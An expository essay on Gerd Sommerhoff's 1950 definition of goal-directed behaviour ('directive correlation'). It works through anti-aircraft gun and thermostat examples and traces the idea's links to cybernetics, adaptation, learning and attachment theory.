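# Sommerhoff's Directive Correlation: A Formal Definition of Goal-Directed Behaviour

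## The problem of purpose in biology before 1950

Directive correlation is a formal definition of goal-directed behaviour that Gerd Sommerhoff, a German-born science teacher in England, proposed in his book *Analytical Biology* (1950). Biologists say that a hawk turns in order to catch a pigeon, and that skin grows in order to close a wound. Sommerhoff wanted to state what makes such sentences true without assuming that skin has a mind or that future events cause present ones. Roughly, he answered that a response and the circumstance it has to fit both depend on something earlier, and that the two would still have matched if that earlier thing had been different. The philosopher Ernest Nagel and the psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby later reworked the idea, and some recent attempts to define optimization in physical systems closely resemble it.

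Explanation by goals is called teleology, a word the philosopher Christian Wolff coined in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). The practice is much older. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, trace two forms of it to ancient Greece. Plato attributed purposes to a craftsman outside the organism who arranged matter for the best, while Aristotle located them in the animal itself, which has the parts it has because its way of life needs them. Descartes and others later set out to explain animal bodies by matter in motion alone. This undermined Aristotle's version more than Plato's, since one could believe, as Robert Boyle did, that the universe runs like a machine and that God built it for a purpose.

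Darwin then removed the need for a builder without settling what biologists mean when they call a particular movement goal-directed. Natural selection can explain how hawks became skilled at catching pigeons, but it does not explain what distinguishes a hawk's flight, as a physical motion, from the flight of a stone that happens to hit a pigeon.

### Explaining an act by what comes after it

Seedlings of the knotweed *Polygonum cespitosum* grow far more root in dry soil than under good conditions. Trewavas (2026), in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, describes these seedlings, which Sonia Sultan grew and photographed, to argue that plants are intelligent and biologically purposeful, so the old question of purpose is still under discussion. Saying that a seedling grows more root in order to get water raises a problem, because the extra water comes after the extra root. If the water explains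 the root, a later event accounts for an earlier one, and nothing else in a biologist's physics or chemistry works that way. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wrote that teleology had a bad name mainly because people had defined it to imply a cause that follows its effect.

A second difficulty arises if the drought never breaks and there is no water within reach. The seedling dies without getting the extra water, so no later event can explain the root growth. Yet its roots grew just as they did in a seedling that lived, and a botanist would describe both plants in the same way. Similarly, a hawk that misses its prey was still hunting. This difficulty is more serious than the first because it would remain even if we allowed causes to act backwards in time.

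Purpose in human action is easy to explain without supposing that a future event causes a present one. A woman walks to a shop to buy milk because she wants milk and believes she can buy it there, and she has both the desire and the belief before she leaves the house. This explains her walk even if the shop turns out to be shut. But nobody has found desires in a root or in the skin at the edge of a cut, so we have no grounds for explaining their growth in the same way.

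A biologist might therefore stop talking about goals and describe only the chain of chemical steps that leads from dry soil to new root. That description could be correct at every step and still omit two things that anyone who watches organisms notices. Quite different chains produce the same sort of result, and when circumstances change, the chain often changes in a way that preserves the result. Mechanistic biology had either to explain these observations away or to find a respectable way of describing them.

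### The answers on offer in the 1940s

Vitalists held that physics and chemistry could not wholly account for living things. Around the turn of the century, the embryologist Hans Driesch attributed the apparent goal-directedness of development to an *entelechy*, an organizing agency at work in the organism, and Henri Bergson appealed to an *élan vital* in his account of evolution. An entelechy avoids backward causation because it is present from the start, but nobody can measure it, and the only evidence for it is the behaviour it was supposed to explain. According to Dresow and Love, vitalism was nearly extinct among professional biologists by the late 1950s, although the doubt behind it, that chemistry alone could build an embryo, lasted longer. The organicists shared the vitalists' interest in purposive phenomena but not their metaphysics.

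E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, also rejected both mechanism and conscious purpose, and in 1945 published a book on what he called the "directiveness" of organic activities. *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018), an abridged reprint of one of its chapters, lists five marks of such activity. It stops when it reaches the goal; it usually persists when it has not; it can vary its methods, or make up for the failure of one by using more of another; it reaches the same end from different starting points; and conditions limit it without determining it. Russell gave very good examples. A newt that has lost the lens of its eye grows a new one from the edge of the iris, which plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo. A northern flicker, a woodpecker that normally lays five to nine eggs, laid seventy-one in seventy-three days when a collector robbed its nest daily. Russell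 also saw that reaching an end is not enough to make an activity goal-directed, because a stone rolls to the bottom of a hill and an inorganic system may come to the same equilibrium from several starting points. He thought the distinctive feature was active persistence, and behind it an element of "effort or striving", mostly unconscious. But an observer can check the first four marks and cannot check striving, and when Russell wrote that the goal somehow enters into the determination of the activity, he left unsolved the original puzzle of how a future goal could affect present behaviour. One of his own examples suggests a better answer. A beetle struggling on its back stops struggling if someone gives it an object to cling to. The beetle's present condition controls its movements, so the explanation does not need a future event.

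Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the feedback account to an anti-aircraft predictor that Wiener and Bigelow tried to build during the Second World War, a device for forecasting where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. With Rosenblueth, they proposed to study both organisms and machines by their inputs and outputs, without examining their internal structure. They counted behaviour as purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. They kept the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the gap between the present state and the final one governs what the object does next. Their example was a torpedo that homes on its target. Each signal from the ship reaches the torpedo before the turn it produces, so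 causes always precede their effects. The account also covers failure. Badly damped feedback overshoots in growing swings, much as the hand of a patient with cerebellar disease does when it carries a glass of water to the mouth. The account fits less well with a snake striking at a frog. The strike is too fast for nerve impulses from the eye to correct it on the way, so Rosenblueth and colleagues classed it as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they had just written that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. (They may have meant only that the snake needs a signal from the frog before it starts.) Only their broad definition of purpose covered both the snake and the torpedo, and they themselves called it "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless".

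### Sommerhoff and his aim

Sommerhoff tried to supply the precise general definition that the 1943 paper lacked. He was born in Wiesbaden in 1915, a great-grandson of Robert and Clara Schumann, and studied engineering in Zurich and then philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. He was interned in Canada as an enemy alien for part of the war, and after his release in 1942 he taught science at the Dragon School in Oxford. *Gerd Sommerhoff, OBE, teacher, inventor, researcher* (Rhodes, 2002) adds that he had been a research fellow in systems theory at University College London and that his autobiography, *Assume Nothing*, described his persecution as a homosexual student under the Nazis. This source is a death notice on an internet newsgroup, so it is weak evidence. His later books dealt with the brain and consciousness.

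*Analytical Biology* is a short book of 208 pages, published by Oxford University Press. Driesch had already used its title for a main division of the Gifford Lectures he gave in 1907. Sommerhoff set out to explain how atoms that are "blind, stupid, and by inclination chaotic" can obey the laws of physics and chemistry and yet combine into organic wholes whose activities look so much like the pursuit of purposes. Ashby copied this statement of the problem into his journal on 26 January 1952. He also reviewed the book that year for a psychiatric journal. His review, *Analytical Biology* (1952), ends with three references, two to his own works and one to the paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow.

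Sommerhoff's aim was limited to stating, in the vocabulary of physics, the property that living activity has when it looks purposive. He left open what mechanism produces that property. Similarly, a clock is accurate if its readings keep in step with the rotation of the earth, and this fully defines accuracy without telling a clockmaker whether to use a pendulum or a quartz crystal. A definition of goal-directedness could likewise apply to the torpedo, the snake and the newt's iris, and leave engineers and physiologists to find out how each one works. But knowing that a process has the property does not explain why it has it, so the definition would help a reader looking for an explanation of life to state the question more precisely, but would not answer it.

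### Terms the definition relies on

The definition uses a handful of ideas from physics and engineering, and a heated house will illustrate nearly all of them. A *variable* is a quantity that can take different values, such as the temperature of the living room. The *state* of a system is the set of values that its variables have at one moment: here the temperature indoors, the temperature outdoors and the output of the boiler. A *deterministic law* is a rule that fixes what comes next once the present state is given. Suppose that in each hour the house closes a tenth of the gap between indoors and outdoors, while the boiler adds some number of degrees. Writing T for the indoor temperature, O for the outdoor temperature and H for what the boiler adds in an hour, the law is

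T (one hour later) = T + (O − T)/10 + H.

If the boiler is off and it is 5 degrees outside, a room at 20 degrees will cool to 18.5 degrees after one hour and 17.15 after two.

If the weather holds and the boiler stays off, the room cools until it too is at 5 degrees, then stays there. A state that the law leaves unchanged is an *equilibrium*. The *basin of attraction* of a target is the set of starting states from which the system ends up in that target. For the cold house, the basin of 5 degrees includes every starting temperature. A light switch is a better example because it has two resting positions, each with its own basin. If you push the switch less than halfway, it springs back, but past halfway it snaps into the other position.

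There are two ways to keep the room at 20 degrees. A thermostat on the living-room wall measures the room's temperature and calls for more heat when it drops below 20. This is *feedback*, in which the system corrects an error after it occurs. Some boilers instead have a sensor on the outside wall and burn harder as soon as the night turns cold, before the room has cooled. This is *feedforward*, in which the system responds to the disturbance without waiting for its effect. The snake's strike is feedforward, since the snake takes in all its information about the frog before it moves. For feedforward to work, the response has to be right the first time. To hold the room at 20 degrees under the law above, the boiler must add (20 − O)/10 degrees each hour, which is 1.5 degrees when it is 5 outside and 2.5 degrees when it is 5 below zero. The weakness of feedforward shows when someone leaves a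 window open. The outdoor sensor registers the same cold as before, so the boiler adds no extra heat and the room gets colder.

In the house with the outdoor sensor, a cold night makes a room at 20 degrees lose heat faster and also makes the boiler burn harder. The rates of heat loss and supply rise and fall together all winter, although the boiler does not measure the loss and the walls do not control the supply. Both rates depend on the weather, which is their *common cause*.

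Finally, *counterfactual variation* means asking what would have happened if some variable had had a different value while the laws stayed the same. Take two houses on a night of 5 degrees. In one, the boiler follows its outdoor sensor and adds 1.5 degrees an hour. In the other, the sensor broke long ago and the boiler is jammed, by chance, at 1.5. Both rooms stay at 20, and a complete record of the night would be the same for both. If the night had been 5 below zero, the first boiler would have added 2.5 and kept its room at 20, while the second would have kept adding 1.5 as its room cooled towards 10. Sommerhoff's definition depends on this difference, so someone who has watched only the mild night cannot tell which house has heating directed at 20 degrees.

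## The 1950 definition, clause by clause

A definition that separates the working boiler from the jammed one has to cover more than the events of one mild night. Sommerhoff's definition has four ingredients, in a fixed order. In the house with the outdoor sensor, the cold comes first, at time t0. At a later time t1, the house loses heat at a certain rate while the boiler supplies heat at a certain rate. Later still, at t2, the room is at 20 degrees.

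Sommerhoff called the earliest of these the *coenetic variable*, from a Greek word for "common", because both heat loss and heat supply depend on it. Its symbol here is C. The boiler's output is the *response*, R. The heat loss, which the response has to fit, is the *environmental variable*, E. The warm room is the *focal condition*, or goal, G.

Temperature varies continuously, so cases are harder to count in the house example than in one with a gun and an aircraft. Suppose that an aircraft can approach a town by any of eight courses, and that the pilot picks one at t0 and holds it. The town has a single gun, which its crew can lock at any of eight bearings. They fire at t1, and at t2 the shell hits or misses. C is the course the pilot picks, E is the aircraft's position at t1, R is the gun's bearing at t1, and G is a hit. Each bearing brings the shell onto exactly one course, and we number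 the bearings so that bearing 1 hits an aircraft on course 1, bearing 2 an aircraft on course 2, and so on.

The aircraft keeps moving while the shell is in the air, so bearing 3 points ahead of an aircraft on course 3. A response and an environmental condition form a *matched pair* if together they lead to G, whether or not they resemble each other. This definition is not circular, because the flight of shells and aircraft determines which pairs match. Anyone could find the matched pairs without knowing how the crew choose their bearing, by running 64 trials, one for each combination of bearing and course. Eight of them would be hits.

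### The two clauses

In substance, Sommerhoff's definition is this. A response R is *directively correlated* with an environmental variable E, with respect to a goal G, if there is an earlier variable C, with a set of alternative values, such that:

(a) any change of C within the set would change both R and E; and

(b) for the actual value of C and every alternative in the set, the resulting values of R and E form a matched pair, where all matched pairs, and no other pairs, lead to G.

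Sommerhoff also required that no law of nature alone determine R once E has its value. He meant this to exclude cases such as a ball settling in a bowl.

To put the clauses in symbols, call the alternative values of C c₁, c₂, and so on up to cₙ. Write r(c) for the response that would occur if C had the value c, and e(c) for the environmental condition that would occur. Then:

(a) whenever cᵢ and cⱼ are different, r(cᵢ) ≠ r(cⱼ) and e(cᵢ) ≠ e(cⱼ);

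(b) r(cᵢ) together with e(cᵢ) leads to G for every i, and r(cᵢ) together with e(cⱼ) does not lead to G whenever e(cᵢ) ≠ e(cⱼ).

For a gun whose crew always choose the right bearing, n is 8, and clause (b) makes 64 claims: 8 combinations hit and 56 miss. Arrows show what depends on what:

```
                 R  (bearing)
              ↗               ↘
C  (course)                       G  (hit)
              ↘               ↗
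                 E  (position)

t0               t1               t2
```

All four arrows run forwards in time and none leaves G, so the hit does not help cause the bearing. The course, which the pilot picked before the crew turned the gun, explains the bearing. No arrow connects R and E either, so the gun does not set the aircraft's course. R and E fit each other only because both depend on C.

Twenty years later Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, took over this scheme and credited it to Sommerhoff. They wrote D for the coenetic variable, which they thought of as a source of disturbance, and S for the environmental variable. They also included a fifth item, the set Z of everything that might happen, good or bad, of which G is the good part. In their example, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. D includes the bird's angle of approach, the hunter's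 posture, the wind and the direction of the light, so a coenetic variable may consist of several quantities.

Conant and Ashby included both the bird and the dynamics of the hunter's gun in S, and used R only for what happens in his brain. For the anti-aircraft gun, counting the bearing as the response is simpler. Either division is legitimate. Whoever applies the definition chooses where the response ends and the environment begins, but has to keep to that choice when checking the clauses.

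### Guns that hit and guns that miss

Comparing four guns shows what each clause contributes. The first gun's crew watch the aircraft and turn the gun to the bearing with the same number as the aircraft's course. The second gun is rusted in place at bearing 3. The third gun's crew sit in a windowless room and choose the bearing by rolling an eight-sided die. The fourth gun's crew work like the first, but someone has swapped two entries in their table of bearings, so they use bearing 5 for course 2 and bearing 2 for course 5. Each gun fires once at an aircraft on each of the eight courses.

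| Gun | Bearings used against courses 1 to 8 | Hits in 8 | Clause broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew follow the observed course | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 | None |
| Rusted onto one bearing | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | (a), and with it (b) |
| Crew roll a die | For example 6, 1, 3, 8, 3, 2, 5, 5 | 1 on average | (a), and with it (b) |
| Two entries exchanged | 1, 5, 3, 4, 2, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | (b) only |

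The rusted gun fails clause (a) because a different course would change the aircraft's position but not the gun's bearing. It also fails clause (b), because a fixed bearing can match only one course.

Clause (a) also fails with the die, though less obviously, because the bearing does vary from shot to shot. The clause requires that a change of course would change the bearing, but the die in the windowless room would have fallen the same way had the pilot picked course 6 instead of course 2. R therefore varies independently of C. The crew hit once in eight shots on average, but about 34 per cent of eight-shot runs produce no hits.

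The rusted gun's hit rate also depends on the pilots' habits. If they take course 3 half the time, it hits half of them. If mountains force every aircraft onto course 3, whatever course the pilot picked at take-off, it hits every one. Clause (b) then holds, because every bearing and position that would occur form a matched pair. Only clause (a) excludes this gun, because a different choice by the pilot would change neither the aircraft's position nor the bearing. Where positions vary, clause (b) would be enough to exclude a rusted gun. Clause (a) is needed where nothing varies and a fixed response succeeds every time, as a jammed boiler would if the weather never changed.

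### Exchanging two responses

The fourth gun differs only slightly from the first. Its crew still watch the aircraft and use each of the eight bearings once, and a change of course still always changes the bearing, so clause (a) still holds. But both of the exchanged shots miss, and the score falls from 8 to 6.

We can therefore test clause (b) by taking two values of C under which the system succeeds, swapping the responses, and checking whether both attempts fail. If they do, the earlier successes depended on which response went with which circumstance. Neither bearing 2 nor bearing 5 is better in general, since each succeeds against one course and fails against the other.

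Suppose instead that the gun fires a shell whose burst covers the whole sky over the town. If any two bearings were exchanged, both shots would still hit, and so would a shot from the rusted gun. The gun's direction plays no part in the defence, so a biologist who watched the crew carefully turn the gun towards each aircraft would be wrong to explain the hits by the turning. The words "but no others" in clause (b) exclude such a case. They are strict enough to cause trouble for responses that succeed when they are only roughly right.

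A shell with a moderate burst also reaches the courses on either side of the one it matches. Exchanging the responses to courses 2 and 5 still makes both shots miss, but exchanging the responses to courses 2 and 3 lets both hit. Clause (b) as it stands therefore fails for the full set of eight courses, even though some of the pairing still matters. It would hold again over courses 1, 3, 5 and 7 alone, since no shell for one of them reaches another.

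### What would have happened on another course

A pilot flies only one course each time. Suppose he flew course 3, the gun was at bearing 3, and the shell hit. Any of the four guns could have produced that record, though the third would have needed some luck. The two clauses still distinguish the guns, because both concern what the bearing would have been if the pilot had picked another course. That depends on the gun, its crew and their instruments as they were that day, and it holds even if no other aircraft ever comes.

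To ask what would have happened, we change only the pilot's choice and keep everything else the same, including the crew, the ammunition, the wind and the laws of motion. If all of these could change at once, the question would have no definite answer. The change must also happen at t0. Suppose a gust carries the aircraft from course 3 to course 4 just after the crew have locked the gun. The shell misses, but the gun may still be directively correlated with the aircraft under the definition, because the gust did not change the pilot's choice. The open window was the same kind of disturbance for the house with the outdoor sensor.

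An investigator can check such a claim in two ways. She can send aircraft along the other courses and watch the gun, which is sound as long as the gun and its crew stay the same between trials. If the crew improve with practice, she is testing a better crew in the eighth trial than in the first. She can also examine the equipment and work out what it would do. If the mount is rusted, for example, she can conclude that the gun could not have followed the other courses. In biology the first method is usually easier, since a physiologist can present a snake with frogs in eight positions long before anyone can trace the nerves that direct its strike.

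### What the definition leaves open

Many arrangements would give the town 8 hits in 8. A gunner might follow the aircraft through binoculars and turn a handwheel, a radar set might drive a motor, or a spy might steal the written orders for the raid and telephone a bearing to the crew. In the spy's case, C is the order, which fixes both the pilot's course and the crew's bearing, so the crew need no information from the aircraft. The two clauses refer only to the values of R and E, not to the machinery that produces them, so all three arrangements satisfy them. Conant and Ashby marked this difference by typeface, using italic capitals for the regulator as an object and Roman capitals for the set of events that occur in it.

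Their own example of two mechanisms with one result is a cow in the cold. A centre in its brain increases the production of heat in muscles and liver when the temperature of the blood falls. That is feedback, and it cannot begin until the blood has cooled a little. But if an experimenter puts a sensitive recorder in the brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, Conant and Ashby wrote, the temperature rises without any fall beforehand, because nerves in the skin have registered the cold air first. The brain centre acts only as a reserve. In either case the cold air is the coenetic variable, and the heat the cow loses and the heat it makes both depend on it. (The reserve works less exactly, since some cooling has to occur before it acts.)

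Sommerhoff's definition covers the snake that gave Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow difficulty. The snake registers the frog's position at t0 and strikes at t1, and the strike counts as goal-directed if the snake would have struck at the frog's new position had the frog been elsewhere. The definition doesn't require that a signal be able to correct the strike on its way, because that is a question about mechanism. A homing torpedo also qualifies if the target's movements at one moment affect both the target's position and the torpedo's heading at the next.

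In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) place Sommerhoff and the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite among those who define goal-directedness by behaviour, and Rosenblueth's group and Nagel among those who define it by internal mechanism. The behavioural label fits Sommerhoff only if "behaviour" includes what a system would do in circumstances that never arise, because the rusted gun and the good gun behave identically as long as the enemy keeps to course 3.

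The clauses also apply regardless of how the crew got the right bearings. An engineer may have calculated them, or the crew may have found them by years of trial and error. Processes like trial and error, which build up a match over time, need a longer interval between t0 and t1 than a single shot does.

### Range as a degree

Whether clauses (a) and (b) hold depends on which alternative values of C are in the set. The gun with two exchanged entries fails when the set contains all eight courses, but it satisfies both clauses when courses 2 and 5 are left out. Even the first gun, which satisfies both clauses over the eight courses, fails if a ninth is added that none of the bearings can reach. A claim that a response is directively correlated with something is therefore incomplete without the *range*, the set of values of C over which the matching holds.

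The range turns a yes-or-no definition into a matter of degree. Under the law of the heated house, a boiler that can add at most 2 degrees an hour can hold the room at 20 degrees on any night when the outside temperature is between 0 and 20. A boiler that can add 3 degrees an hour can do so down to 10 below zero. The second boiler has the greater degree of directive correlation because it can cope with every night the first can, as well as colder ones.

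Comparisons are harder when neither range contains the other. Suppose one town's gun can be right on courses 1 to 3 and another's on courses 4 to 8. The second gun covers more courses, but the first is more useful if pilots nearly always come by course 1. To rank the two we need a further measure, such as the number of alternatives or how often each occurs, and the definition does not supply one. Conant and Ashby stressed that their formulation needs no numerical scale on any of its variables. The two clauses don't need one either, and would apply just as well if the courses had names instead of numbers. Without a scale, however, the degree is only a partial ordering.

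A small range can also arise by chance. Suppose someone fills in the crew's table of bearings by rolling a die once for each course, and the crew always follow the table. The bearing then depends on the course, unlike that of the gun whose crew roll the die afresh at every shot. About 26 per cent of such tables would contain at least two correct entries, and over those courses the gun would satisfy both clauses, although nobody had tried to choose correct bearings. A table correct for all eight courses would turn up about once in 16.8 million attempts. So when a zoologist finds that an animal's response suits two different circumstances, chance remains a plausible explanation, but it becomes much less plausible as the range grows.

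The range also lets a biologist describe a hawk that misses its pigeon. Clause (b) covers the actual value of C as well as the alternatives. Hawk and pigeon did not form a matched pair on that flight, so strictly the definition does not apply with the catch as its goal. The biologist can still say that the hawk's turns are directively correlated with the pigeon's over a certain range of speeds and distances, and that this pigeon was outside that range.

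According to Lee and McShea, Sommerhoff and Nagel asked only whether a system can reach its goal from various starting points, which classifies the system as plastic or not but ignores degrees of plasticity. They object that this test shows little, because something moving at random along a line or over a plane will eventually reach any goal if no boundary or repelling force prevents it. They instead measure plasticity by how much longer a path becomes as the starting distance grows, compared with the path of an ideal traveller who heads straight for the goal.

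The objection is much weaker against Sommerhoff's definition than against one that mentions only starting points and arrival. A random walker's steps do not depend on where it started, so they violate clause (a), as the die does. Arriving at some unspecified time is also a weaker achievement than bringing about G at t2. Lee and McShea are right that each application of the clauses gives a yes or a no, but directive correlation can still vary in degree, because the range over which the answer is yes can be large or small. Lee and McShea instead measure the efficiency of the journey. A bacterium that reached the sugar from every point in a dish by long, wasteful routes would have a wider range than one that went straight to it from a few points and failed from the rest, though its paths would be longer.

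### Why it is not a correlation coefficient

Sommerhoff's term "correlation" can be confused with the statistical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the usual statistical sense, in which two events A and B are correlated when the probability that both occur differs from the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B. Suppose that pilots use the eight courses equally often, and consider the gun with exchanged entries. The aircraft is on course 2 one time in eight, and the gun is at bearing 5 one time in eight. If these events were independent, they would coincide one time in 64, but they coincide one time in eight. They are therefore strongly correlated, even though the shell misses every time they coincide.

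The same dependence appears in any table that gives each course a different bearing, because the course then determines the bearing completely. There are 40,320 such tables, but only one gives a hit on all eight courses. Statistical dependence can show that R varies with E, but G determines which values should go together, and the calculation does not include G.

A correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, can mislead in the same way. If the numbers of the courses and bearings are treated as quantities and the aircraft takes each course once, the first gun has a coefficient of 1. Swapping neighbouring entries (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8) makes the gun miss every time, yet the coefficient is still high, at 0.90. If every pilot takes course 3, neither course nor bearing varies, and the coefficient is undefined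 because its formula divides by zero. The first gun is still directively correlated with the aircraft, since it would have aimed correctly on the other seven courses.

Statisticians had a tool that looks closer to Sommerhoff's diagram. In *Statistical Methods in Biology*, the geneticist Sewall Wright drew arrows between variables and gave each arrow a number called a path coefficient, which, unlike a correlation coefficient, has a direction. He wrote the variable at the head of the arrows as a weighted sum of the variables at their tails. Such a diagram can have arrows from C to both R and E, as Sommerhoff's does. But a weighted sum can't represent whether two variables match, as the arrows into G require. For the crew who roll a die, if the pilots again use all eight courses equally often, a shot at bearing 2 is as likely to hit as one at bearing 7, and an aircraft on course 2 is as likely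 to be hit as one on course 7. Both arrows into G therefore get a coefficient of zero, although bearing and position together determine whether each shot hits.

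## From a single act to adaptation, learning and evolution

Neither clause limits the time that passes between C and R. The gun's crew need only a few seconds, but the definition would still apply if they needed a year. Sommerhoff used this freedom to bring several biological ideas under one relation. Directive correlation covers reflexes and skilled movements when the interval is seconds or less, learning and development when it is anything up to a lifetime, and inherited adaptation when it spans many generations.

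### Three intervals

If you turn your head to the right while looking at a distant tree, your eyes turn left in their sockets by the same angle, and the image of the tree stays still on the retina. The balance organs of the inner ear trigger this eye movement, which starts about a hundredth of a second after the head moves. C is the turn of the head, E is the direction of the tree relative to the head, R is the turn of the eyes, and G is a steady image. If the head turns 10 degrees to the right, the tree shifts 10 degrees to the left relative to the head, and only an eye movement of 10 degrees to the left keeps the image steady. People who have lost this reflex through damage to the inner ear see the street bounce as they walk.

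Now suppose you put on new spectacles that magnify by 10 per cent. When you turn your head by 10 degrees, the tree appears to move by 11, but your eyes still turn by 10, and the scene seems to swim. Over hours or days, the brain learns to turn the eyes by 11 degrees, and the swimming stops. Here C is the strength of the lenses, E is how far the view shifts for each degree of head movement, and R is how far the eyes turn for each degree. G is still a steady image. Weaker lenses would have shifted the view less and led to a smaller correction. Clause (b) may still fail an hour after you put the spectacles on, but it may hold a week later.

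The coat colour of rock pocket mice in the American south-west is an example of inherited adaptation. The mice are mostly sandy on pale rock and dark on old lava flows. C is the colour of the rock over the many generations that mice have lived on it, E is the colour of the ground beneath a mouse on a given night, R is the colour of its coat, and G is that an owl overhead fails to see the mouse. Moving dark mice to pale rock and sandy mice to lava would exchange the responses and make both groups easier to see.

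| Interval between C and R | C | E | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a hundredth of a second | Turn of the head | Direction of the tree relative to the head | Turn of the eyes | Steady image |
| Hours or days | Strength of the new lenses | Shift of the view per degree of head turn | Eye turn per degree of head turn | Steady image |
| Many generations | Colour of the rock in the past | Colour of the ground tonight | Colour of the coat | Owl fails to see the mouse |

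The same trait can meet the definition over one interval and fail it over another. A pale mouse that wanders onto lava stays pale for the hour it takes to cross, so over that hour its coat violates clause (a), like the gun rusted onto one bearing. Over many generations, the coat does depend on the rock. A biologist who calls the coat "adapted" therefore has to state how far back C lies as well as the range. Ordinary usage hides the difference in timescale, since we say both that a traveller adapts to the heat and that a camel is adapted to it.

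The longest interval also raises a problem for the definition that the others do not. If the rock had been pale all along, different mice would be living there now, so we cannot sensibly ask what colour this particular mouse would have been. R has to be the coat colour of whatever mice live at that spot. Chance is another problem, because a dark coat can spread only if a mutation produces one, and on some lava flows that may never have happened. Clause (b) requires a match for every alternative value of C, but a geneticist can usually claim only that a match would have been likely. Even that claim holds only for some colours, since mammals have no green pigment and mice living on moss would probably not turn green.

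The definition is not restricted to these three intervals, and a failure over a short interval may originate in a much longer one. A snowshoe hare takes some weeks to turn white in autumn as the days shorten. The change of season is C, since it both shortens the days and brings the snow. The hare's response follows a timetable that evolved over many generations, when snow arrived at a fairly regular date. Where winters have become milder, white hares now sit on brown ground for part of the autumn, because their bodies still respond to day length as before but day length has become a worse guide to snow. The eye reflex also depends on longer intervals. It works well within a second only if earlier learning has set it to suit the lenses, and this learning is possible only because our ancestors, like the hare's, passed on brains that can adjust the reflex.

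### From single responses to a whole organism

Sommerhoff built up coordination, regulation and the unity of an organism from directive correlations that serve one another's goals. Regulation is the simplest, because it requires only that the goal be to keep some quantity within limits. The cow that produces more heat in a cold wind, for example, is regulating its temperature.

Coordination involves at least two responses. When you bring a book closer, your eyes turn inwards so that both point at the page, and the lens in each eye becomes rounder to focus on it. If the eyes turned correctly but the lenses stayed set for the far wall, you would see one blurred page. If the lenses adjusted and the eyes did not turn, you would see two sharp ones. The distance of the book is C, and a single sharp image is G. From the point of view of the eye muscles, the state of the lens is one of the circumstances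 that their own action has to fit, so it can stand in the place of E. The muscles of the lens have the same relation to the turning of the eyes. Coordination is therefore directive correlation between parts of one body, and it needs no overseer that compares the parts, provided that each part responds correctly to the distance. (The two are also wired together. If you cover one eye and focus the other on something near, the covered eye still turns inwards.)

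To get from coordination to a whole organism, we have to consider goals that are conditions for other goals. A hawk can follow and catch a pigeon only if its view stays steady while its head moves. Eating the pigeon then feeds the muscles that turn its head and eyes, which helps the hawk keep its view steady in later hunts. A warehouse full of working thermostats also has many directive correlations, but it isn't an organism, because none of these correlations helps another to succeed.

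Unlike the vitalists' entelechy, this gives "organic unity" a meaning that an observer can check, by stopping a single process and seeing which other goals then fail. But the test does not tell us where an organism ends. Fig trees depend on wasps for pollination, and the wasps breed only inside figs, so the goals of each serve those of the other as plainly as a hawk's eyes serve its stomach. A boiler keeps a homeowner warm, and the homeowner pays for its gas. If mutual service were enough, the two would make up one living thing. I think the best available answer is that unity is a matter of degree and that the ties inside a hawk are far more numerous, but somebody then has to decide how many ties are enough.

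### Sommerhoff's later work

Sommerhoff returned to the general theory in an essay, *The Abstract Characteristics of Living Systems*, published in *Systems Thinking* (1969), a collection edited by the Australian social scientist Fred Emery. He then turned to the brain in *Logic of the Living Brain* (Sommerhoff, 1974), which is nearly twice as long as *Analytical Biology*. In *Life, Brain and Consciousness* (Sommerhoff, 1989) he moved from the general dynamics of living systems to the physical processes of consciousness. He held that scientists would not understand how mind and brain are related until they identified consciousness and self-consciousness with particular properties of a system. *Understanding Consciousness* (Sommerhoff, 2000) took up the same problem in a much shorter book.

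Sommerhoff's subject changed more than his method. He still began with a familiar way of talking and looked for the physical property behind it. In the 1990s he insisted that a theory of consciousness should deal with what people ordinarily mean by the word, which includes forms of awareness that we readily grant to creatures without language. Physiologists could usefully search the brain for what produces consciousness only once that property was clearly defined.

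The biggest change was that the analysis had to include more about the inside of the system. The 1950 definition leaves the mechanism open, but Sommerhoff's later account of consciousness relies on three categories of *internal representation*, which are states inside the organism that stand for something else, such as an object in its surroundings. He argued that these representations could explain awareness of the world, of oneself and of one's own thoughts, as well as the felt qualities of experience, and that each category could be defined in physical and functional terms. R and E alone could not provide such an account, because two animals might respond identically over the whole range of C even if only one of them had an inner state that stood for the prey.

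Representations fit naturally into the older scheme because something has to connect C to R. Suppose a frog hops behind a log and a snake goes to wait at the other end. The frog's direction before it disappeared is C. The frog is out of sight by the time the snake arrives, so the snake must have retained some trace of that direction. Such a trace is easy to define physically, but it is much harder to show that any arrangement of traces amounts to feeling or seeing something, and even an exact definition of directive correlation does not help with this.

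### Attachment theory

The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby tried to explain why small children cling to their mothers and suffer when separated from them. In *Attachment*, he wrote that a child's crawling, following and crying predictably keep the mother near. He called such behaviour "goal-corrected" and thought it had evolved mainly because it protected the young from predators.

All of this is easy to describe in Sommerhoff's terms. When a mother gets up and walks towards the door, her setting off is C, her position a few seconds later is E, the direction in which the child crawls is R, and closeness is G. If she had gone to the window, the child would have crawled there instead. Over the first years of life, C might be the person who regularly looks after the child, since that determines both who is likely to help later and whom the child learns to follow. Over evolutionary time, C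 would include the dangers that infants faced. Bowlby's "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", the surroundings in which the behaviour evolved, resembles Sommerhoff's range, though the range can also include circumstances in which no child has ever lived.

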